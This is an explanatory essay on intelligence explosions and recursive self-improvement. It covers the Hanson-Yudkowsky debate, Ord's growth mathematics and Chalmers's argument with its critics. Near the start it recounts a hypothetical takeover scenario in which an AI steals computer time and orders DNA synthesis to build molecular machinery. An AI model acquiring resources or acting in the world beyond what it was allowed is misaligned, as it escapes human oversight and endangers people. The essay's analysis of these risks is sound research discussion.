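Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake. To show that a valuable idea can still stay hidden, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had then proved despite a million-dollar prize. He added that a proof can take a lot of work to find and still look elegant in hindsight. The proof of November 2026 doesn't undermine that point, since it took more than 150 years to find, but a language model helped find it, and Byrnes considers that kind of AI a dead end.

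In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, a fast, sudden takeoff and an intelligence explosion occur together. An AI learns to improve its own software, then buys or steals time on many more computers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors. Yudkowsky warned that any story this detailed adds many assumptions. This one requires the laboratory work to succeed almost at once, which is a separate assumption from the AI improving its software.

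Neither a fast takeoff nor an intelligence explosion happens in the future he called an "intelligence fizzle". Engineers build an AI as clever as John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and a million copies achieve little more than one. Companies find it cheaper to employ people, and chips stop improving because faster ones are hardly worth buying. Current AI already does too much useful work for this version to be believable, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a milder one, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In it, progress flattens because more compute and data cannot produce good judgment, or because chips and electricity run short, but today's models still have large effects as they spread through the economy.

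### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Much of this argument goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men expected machine intelligence to bring extremely fast change. Hanson had modelled an economy of scanned human minds running on computers. It doubled in size in a matter of months, even though no mind in it was smarter than a human. The two men disagreed about whether one AI project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

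Hanson asked his readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that are good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that this plan had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding a few years after the demonstration, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

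Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because the tools improved while the brains that designed them stayed the same. He called such an unchanging part a "protected level". For example, scientific discoveries lead to further discoveries, but scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no protected level. Yudkowsky thought a weak AI would fail to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its brain, but a strong one would improve faster than the old growth curves. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours.

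Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson trusted ideas that economists had already tested, and he complained that Yudkowsky's theory was new and had passed no such test. When he checked it against history, it seemed to imply that writing was a main cause of farming, but few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for their crops. Yudkowsky preferred to compare the effort put into searching for better designs with the quality of the designs found. Our ancestors had evolved under roughly constant selection pressure, and successive gains in intelligence had not taken exponentially longer, which suggested to him that an AI could also keep improving.

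Modern AI has provided more direct evidence. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) scored predictions from the book in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, an enormous hand-built database of facts that Hanson found promising, would lead nowhere, and he was probably right that AI would arrive before scanned brains. Hanson did better on the questions closer to the main dispute. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have trouble sharing what their systems learned or using one another's improvements. Instead, most developers settled on one design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with text, speech and images. Yudkowsky also thought algorithms mattered much more than compute. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's, but language models have needed vastly more computing power.

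Other evidence is harder to assign to either side. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge matters little. But language models are far more general, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written, as Hanson's view would suggest. Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3 proved him right, because such a simple design worked across so many subjects. 1a3orn searched the book for that prediction and found no clear version of it.

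1a3orn gave Hanson a slight lead. But the predictions concern how powerful AI is developed, and Yudkowsky's central claim is about what happens once AI can redesign itself. Language models have made it much less likely that a small team will start an intelligence explosion on a computer in a basement, but they have done less to rule one out at a large company with its own data centres. Such a company, using each model to help build the next, resembles UberTool far more than Engelbart's team did. Davidson points out that it might keep its best AI for research rather than sell it. Rivals would then learn less from it, which was one of Hanson's conditions for a single winner.

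Anthropic agrees with Hanson that most AI progress is incremental, since researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. But it says Claude does this kind of work well. If thousands of AI agents can supply the small insights Hanson describes, a company may no longer need the large outside community that Engelbart lacked. It would still need people to choose the problems, at least for now.

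### What the words mean in 2026

Experts use the main terms differently. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026 by the Oxford philosopher Ord, uses the term "very inclusively". Ord's definition covers everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic while people still set the direction, which counts as recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition but not under Anthropic's.

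In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it so inconsistently. In its loosest sense, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost any invention. They ask instead whether AI progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Full automation would not guarantee this, because if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, AI could build each successor without human help and still make slower and slower progress.

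Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. This is far stricter than Good's idea, which required only that machines keep designing better machines until they far surpassed people. An AI whose capabilities doubled every week for a year would not qualify. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capabilities will become infinite. If he is right, hardly anyone expects an intelligence explosion by this definition, even among people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

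## Fast, faster and infinite growth: the mathematics of a singularity

Growth that reaches infinity on a particular date sounds absurd, but the equation for it differs only slightly from the one for compound interest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord starts from

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is an elasticity that describes how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. When A rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about r%.

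If r is 0, capability doesn't affect the rate, and A grows in a straight line. If r is below 0, each improvement makes the next one slower. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate. Above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and A approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this last kind of growth singular.

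The table sets k to 1 and starts A at 1, so that every process begins at the same speed.

| r | Kind of growth | Years to grow a thousandfold | Years to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Linear | 999 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 61 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 | Never |
| 1.1 | Singular | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | Singular | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | Singular | 0.999 | 1 |

When the exponent r is above 1, growth becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years. This follows from a solution in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a short note by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003). Moravec remarked that the date of the singularity moves further away as the exponent approaches 1 but never disappears. At r = 1.01, it is a century away. He had been surprised that an exponent as modest as 2 produced a singularity at all.

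Recent economic models usually take A to be the efficiency of AI software. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and these models give r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add once they begin to duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is singular if λ is larger than β, and economists try to determine whether it is from data on past research. Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an explosion in AI labour, since the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer.

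### A population formula that expired in November 2026

The best-known attempt to find singular growth in real data concerned people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This is the solution of Ord's equation with r very close to 2, and it typically missed the estimates by about 7%. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and grow faster still. On such a curve, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the implied doubling times as 30 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and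 six months at the end of 2025.

The paper's subtitle gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the margin of error was five and a half years either way and that the day was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. It then failed because people chose to have fewer children. For the beginning of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people, but the real figure was a little over 8 billion.

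Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that an infinity of this kind is no more reason to reject a growth model than it is to reject Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present. That is a reasonable test, but the population formula fit nearly two thousand years of history, and nothing in that fit showed when the formula would stop working.

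### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Ord's first equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular, because r is either above 1 or not. To find out whether this is true in general, he replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

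t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral has a finite value, A reaches infinity at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (The rate f(A) also has to stay above zero all the way up, or A would get stuck.)

The condition is easier to see in the time that successive doublings take. These figures start from A = 2 and use natural logarithms.

| Rate of improvement | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | All doublings together |
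| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | No limit |
| A log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | No limit |
| A (log A)² | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

If A grows at a rate of A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into half a year. With a rate of A log A, the doublings also keep getting shorter, so A grows faster than any exponential. But their lengths shrink only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. Starting from 2, capability would be about 1.1 million after three years and a 45-digit number after five. If the rate is A(log A)² instead, A again becomes infinite in a finite time.

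Kurzweil preferred the A log A form, which he proposed in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge. He compared knowledge to a network. If the internet doubles in size, he reasoned, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them grows only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows as n log n. He also doubted any equation that produced infinite knowledge, because he thought a finite world could not contain it. Ord gives a similar justification, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A.

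Sandberg found a weak point in Kurzweil's earlier version of the model, from 2001, which avoids infinity because the resources that go into computing grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. If greater knowledge also made the economy grow faster, and so supplied more resources, the equations would again have a singularity. Ord is cautious about A log A for a different reason, which is that it occupies a very narrow strip between exponential and singular growth, and slightly more duplication of effort would push it out of that strip. He says that if continuous equations were the right way to describe AI progress, growth in this strip would deserve little more than a footnote.

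### Why generations change the result

AI improves in steps. Developers train a model and use it to help design the next, but they can't benefit from the new model until it is ready. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. A tenth of a second is too short to matter, but a step in AI development may last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

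Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per year. If the improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If instead each generation takes a year and adds A² to the capability of the one before, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is explosive, but A never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if each generation adds more than A², or if generations get shorter but can't fall below some minimum length.

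To reach infinity at a finite date, the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Ord writes Tₙ for the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. His Singularity Theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
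- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish by any given date, so A is still finite then. If the improvements have a finite total, A stays bounded however many generations there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many generations finish within a finite time, and A grows past every level.

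Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly missing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In his other example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less time, and adds just 1/n to A. Here A reaches infinity after about 100 years.

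The comparison also shows why "singular" should not be treated as another word for "fast". Fifty years into the process that reaches infinity, A has gained only about 69. The process with no singularity passed that level in its third generation, so people living through it would be far more alarmed.

Ord gets the same result without the artificial assumption that improvement comes in sudden steps. He uses a smooth equation in which today's rate of improvement depends on capability some fixed time ago, and it has no singularity either. The delay is what prevents one, so he warns against using doubling time in place of generation time. If each yearly generation improves on the last by a larger factor, the doubling time falls towards zero, but the generation time is still a year.

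### Solomonoff's computers that speed up their own design

An early model of AI progress shows what shrinking generations would require. Ord describes it in a simplified form. Suppose that AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

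2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

If computing speed doubles in two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and the next doubling has to take about 17 hours. The twentieth has to take about two minutes. A fast enough mind might conceivably design a chip in two minutes, but the chip would also have to be manufactured in that time.

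Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is a little more realistic. It keeps the human computer scientists and adds AI to their number at a rate that depends on spending. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and every two once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones. If one year's spending at the starting price buys AI equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth eventually comes from feedback, in which added AI speeds up the improvement in computing power per dollar and so makes further AI cheaper.

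Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid before that point, and that the shakiest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. He still thought the scientific community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much he could weaken the feedback between knowledge and computing power and still get a singularity. He first assumed that each advance in knowledge multiplied computing power, but admitted that this was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, progress was exponential. When it grew with the square of knowledge, the singularity returned. Moravec suggested this could happen if knowledge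 both improved each computer and increased the number of computers.

A minimum generation time prevents infinite growth in finite time in all these models, but it doesn't slow growth immediately. If no doubling in the series above can take less than a month, the first five are unaffected and make computers 32 times as fast in just under four years. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. By the end of year five, computers are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start, and growth is exponential, though still extremely fast.

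The minimum depends on what AI is improving. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the program that surrounds a finished model and directs its work takes seconds. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* likewise puts the shortest delays in software and the longest in building new chip factories. The quickest loop is not necessarily the most useful, because a model that keeps rewriting the program around it may improve for a while, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

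### Growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent

Suppose that a measure of AI capability, A, rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This growth is super-exponential because its rate is increasing. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^r would conclude that r was above 1 and try to calculate when A would become infinite.

If the pattern continues, with growth of 120% in the twelfth month, capability rises about 310-fold in one year and 81-million-fold in two, but it does not become infinite on any date. Ord's continuous version, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, rises even faster and is also finite for every t.

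The early data would be badly misleading. Between the first month and the second, the growth rate doubles while capability rises by only 10%, which implies that r is about 8.3. The next two monthly estimates are 3.2 and 2.1, and by the end of the year the estimate has fallen to about 1.1. It always stays above 1, so every measurement implies a singularity, even though none ever occurs.

A record of a limited period cannot establish whether growth is singular, because the blow-up condition depends on what happens at every higher level of capability. Slow growth now could give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. Ord still counts an r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as evidence against, but he would also look at how r has been changing and how far generation times can fall. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement,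 similarly notes that AI systems might get better at improving AI for a few generations without this leading to sustained acceleration.

### When the yardstick creates the singularity

All of this assumes that A is a number, but there is no agreed way to put a number on intelligence. In chess, for example, computers' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Similarly, each equal increase in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies its odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. There may be no answer to whether such progress is "really" linear or exponential.

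This choice often doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so switching to a logarithmic scale cannot remove the singularity. The same switch can turn a double exponential into an ordinary exponential, so whether progress is faster than exponential depends partly on the scale.

The exceptions are scales with a top. Imagine an AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. Its progress is perfectly steady, and after ten months it makes no mistakes. Now measure the same system by the average number of tasks it completes per failure:

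| Month | Tasks correct | Tasks per failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column is an exact case of singular growth with r = 2, the exponent that von Foerster and his colleagues found in world population. Engineers often use a measure of this kind, the mean time between failures. Here it does become infinite, and nothing remarkable happens. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained an infinity at the outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

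METR's time horizon has the same problem, since it too can rise without limit as the success rate nears 100%. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable on tasks like METR's. The model might still lack originality or learn more slowly from experience than a person, and a different system might do the same tasks with far less compute. Efficiency has a related weakness as a measure, because even unlimited effective compute might not make a model good at work that nobody can write a clear marking scheme for. A curve on any of these charts could therefore have a true mathematical singularity without indicating superintelligence.

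### Ceilings and phases

Real growth meets limits. The S-curve that Modis fitted to so many trends comes from subtracting a braking term from the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

As A approaches the ceiling K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Singular growth can meet a ceiling in the same way. If the rate is A²(1 − A/K) and the ceiling is one million times the starting level, A would become infinite after one year without the ceiling. With it, A follows almost exactly the same path while it grows a thousandfold and reaches half the ceiling after almost exactly one year, so the singular model is accurate until shortly before growth levels off.

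The ceiling might be very high. Ord mentions the limits of reasoning itself, since even a perfect reasoner cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead. But progress could also stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because the training data lacks information that people never write down. Different intelligence explosions might therefore end at different levels.

Ord thinks a limit on speed may come before any of these. If generations cannot get shorter than some minimum, and each one improves capability by a constant percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate. For example, if each generation takes a year and raises capability by half, capability grows 1.5-fold a year. If AI cut the generation time to a month and no further, capability would grow about 130-fold a year.

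Putting the limits together, Ord sketches an intelligence explosion that goes through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so this phase is super-exponential, although the climb slows as the generation time nears its minimum.
3. AI does all the research at machine speed. Growth is exponential again, but much steeper than before.
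4. Capability approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the whole path turns out to have been the lower part of an S-curve.

The sketch contains no singularity, and Ord is not confident that even this much will happen. According to the summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace. The levelling off in the fourth phase would offer little protection if it began only after AI had far surpassed the people trying to control it.

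## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The shape of an intelligence explosion matters only if one can happen, and the main reason to think so is still the short argument that Good gave in 1965. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
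4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step is a prediction that needs its own support. Few people dispute the second. The third follows from the first two, because people designed the first machine and a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The fourth doesn't follow from the third, because the improvements might shrink with each new machine until they became negligible.

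### Chalmers's version

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

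1. Barring what he calls defeaters, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.

Chalmers's argument concludes that there will be superintelligence, and he chose slow timescales to keep that prediction conservative. He wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

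A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are a lack of interest in building more intelligent systems, or active efforts by people or AI systems to prevent it.

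A system that cannot design a much better successor lacks the ability to do so, so diminishing returns do not count as a defeater in this sense. If the term were not restricted in this way, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

The conclusion follows logically from the premises, and philosophical argument can answer claims that one of the premises is impossible in principle. Whether the premises are true, and on what timescale, depends on facts about brains, algorithms and the difficulty of research.

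### Building human-level AI

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

The classic philosophical objections to machine intelligence do little to weaken this argument. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replied that even if this is so, engineers could build a device that uses whatever process the brain uses. John Searle argued that a machine might behave like a person without having a mind. For this argument Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent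 output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

Chalmers's evolutionary argument has a subtler weakness. Intelligent life may be extremely unlikely to evolve, but nobody exists to notice its absence on the planets where it never did. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers took this point from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom and reduced the evolutionary argument to a supporting role.

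In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a more practical objection. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes it, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create an equivalent from scratch, and Allen did not expect human-level AI by 2045. He and Greaves called the obstacle to understanding the brain the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

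Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Events have supported the general point, though not through scanning. Developers built language models from scratch and trained them on text without a finished theory of the brain, and slow progress in neuroscience has not held the models back. Whether they already count as "AI" in Chalmers's sense depends on how much weight to give the tasks they still do badly.

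Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* later applied the complexity brake to AI research. It argues that models become central to building their successors, but that friction grows too, and that the more compute and agents a laboratory uses on a problem, the more it loses to repetition. This version is an objection to the third premise, and a much stronger one than Allen's original.

### Going beyond human level

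The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI, because some methods cannot easily be extended to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of human reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but could not be improved to produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would also be no cleverer than the original, although a fast one might help with the research. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. They have been doing both for years, which makes the second premise the best supported of the three.

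Someone could still object that human intelligence is close to the maximum. François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning software Keras, made a similar argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that if the brain were what limited problem-solving, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that the limit must lie in their surroundings.

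Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He argued that human brains all have the same design and differ slightly in size. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it cannot have contained much new machinery. If a mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have the full set, too few for natural selection to build on. He concluded that the differences between people are therefore weak evidence about what other designs could do. He compared Chollet's reasoning to that of a chimpanzee who observes that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets and concludes that nothing with a brain ever will.

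I. J. Good's argument depends on intelligence being able to rise at least somewhat above the human level. This reply gives good reason to expect that it can, but leaves open how hard that would be to achieve.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chollet's deeper objection was that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands and a mouth. If intelligence is always intelligence at particular tasks, a machine cannot simply have more of it. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

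The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including those in which the past reveals nothing about the future. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. An old rule due to Laplace says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a chance of one in six. After a thousand heads and no tails, it gives heads a chance of about 99.9%. A forecaster who considered every sequence of tosses equally likely would still say 50%, however many heads had come up. Laplace's rule does better in any world that contains biased coins, and hardly worse if the coin is fair.

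Laplace's rule has limits on a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT. It settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person spots the pattern and predicts each toss after that. So a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, at least in worlds with patterns, such as ours. This answers the objection based on the theorem, but it leaves open whether all the abilities people care about rise together.

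Chollet's later work allows for degrees of intelligence. He has proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and some systems can do this more efficiently than others. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not depend on what counts as intelligence. It needs only an ability G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still, and another ability H that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, H explodes along with G.

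This version of the argument needs evidence that the abilities rise together. Chalmers thought the link was more plausible for science than for happiness or wisdom. Current AI gives some reason for caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, above all code and mathematics. Getting better at those tasks need not make a model better at judging which questions are worth asking. An explosion in programming ability could therefore leave some important abilities far behind.

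### Whether each mind makes the next one harder to build

The argument depends most on the third premise, which Chalmers defends step by step. Suppose AI₁, the first system more intelligent than its creators, exceeds them by some ratio, say 10%. If every system can build a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Faster hardware would shorten each generation.

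But suppose the gains shrink by half each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The improvements then never end, but together they come to only about 21%. To rule this out, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

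A parody shows how much the argument depends on this premise. After a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested that the same reasoning should apply to teaching, and Chalmers wrote the argument out. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better than her colleagues may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually set a limit. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if AI design is different, the reason must be some fact about AI design.

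Chalmers offered one such fact in his original paper. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the Turing example is a single point from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the same returns continue through many rounds of improvement. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines could not design anything. These criticisms seem right, and they leave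 the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also gave five reasons to expect it to fail:

- A claim of sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary, and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Drug research produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
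- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time disappears, the algorithm is still only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits get in the way, as they have for chipmakers, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

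The second reason is the most important. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the deepest and wariest. One reply is that AI would be a better angler than any human. Thorstad answers that the scarcity affects every angler. That is correct, but better and more numerous anglers can still catch more fish even as the pond gets harder to fish. The outcome depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, which has to be measured.

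His evidence for the fifth reason is weaker than it looks. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so for those two games at least, whether the gains count as linear depends on the choice of scale.

Thorstad is more convincing about Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes the speed of progress with a simple formula:

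rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. If an AI supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which gives singular growth. He reasoned that computers had been doubling in capability about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, so each gain must have been getting easier. But Thorstad points out that keeping chips on their historical path took about eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971, so the effort was not constant.

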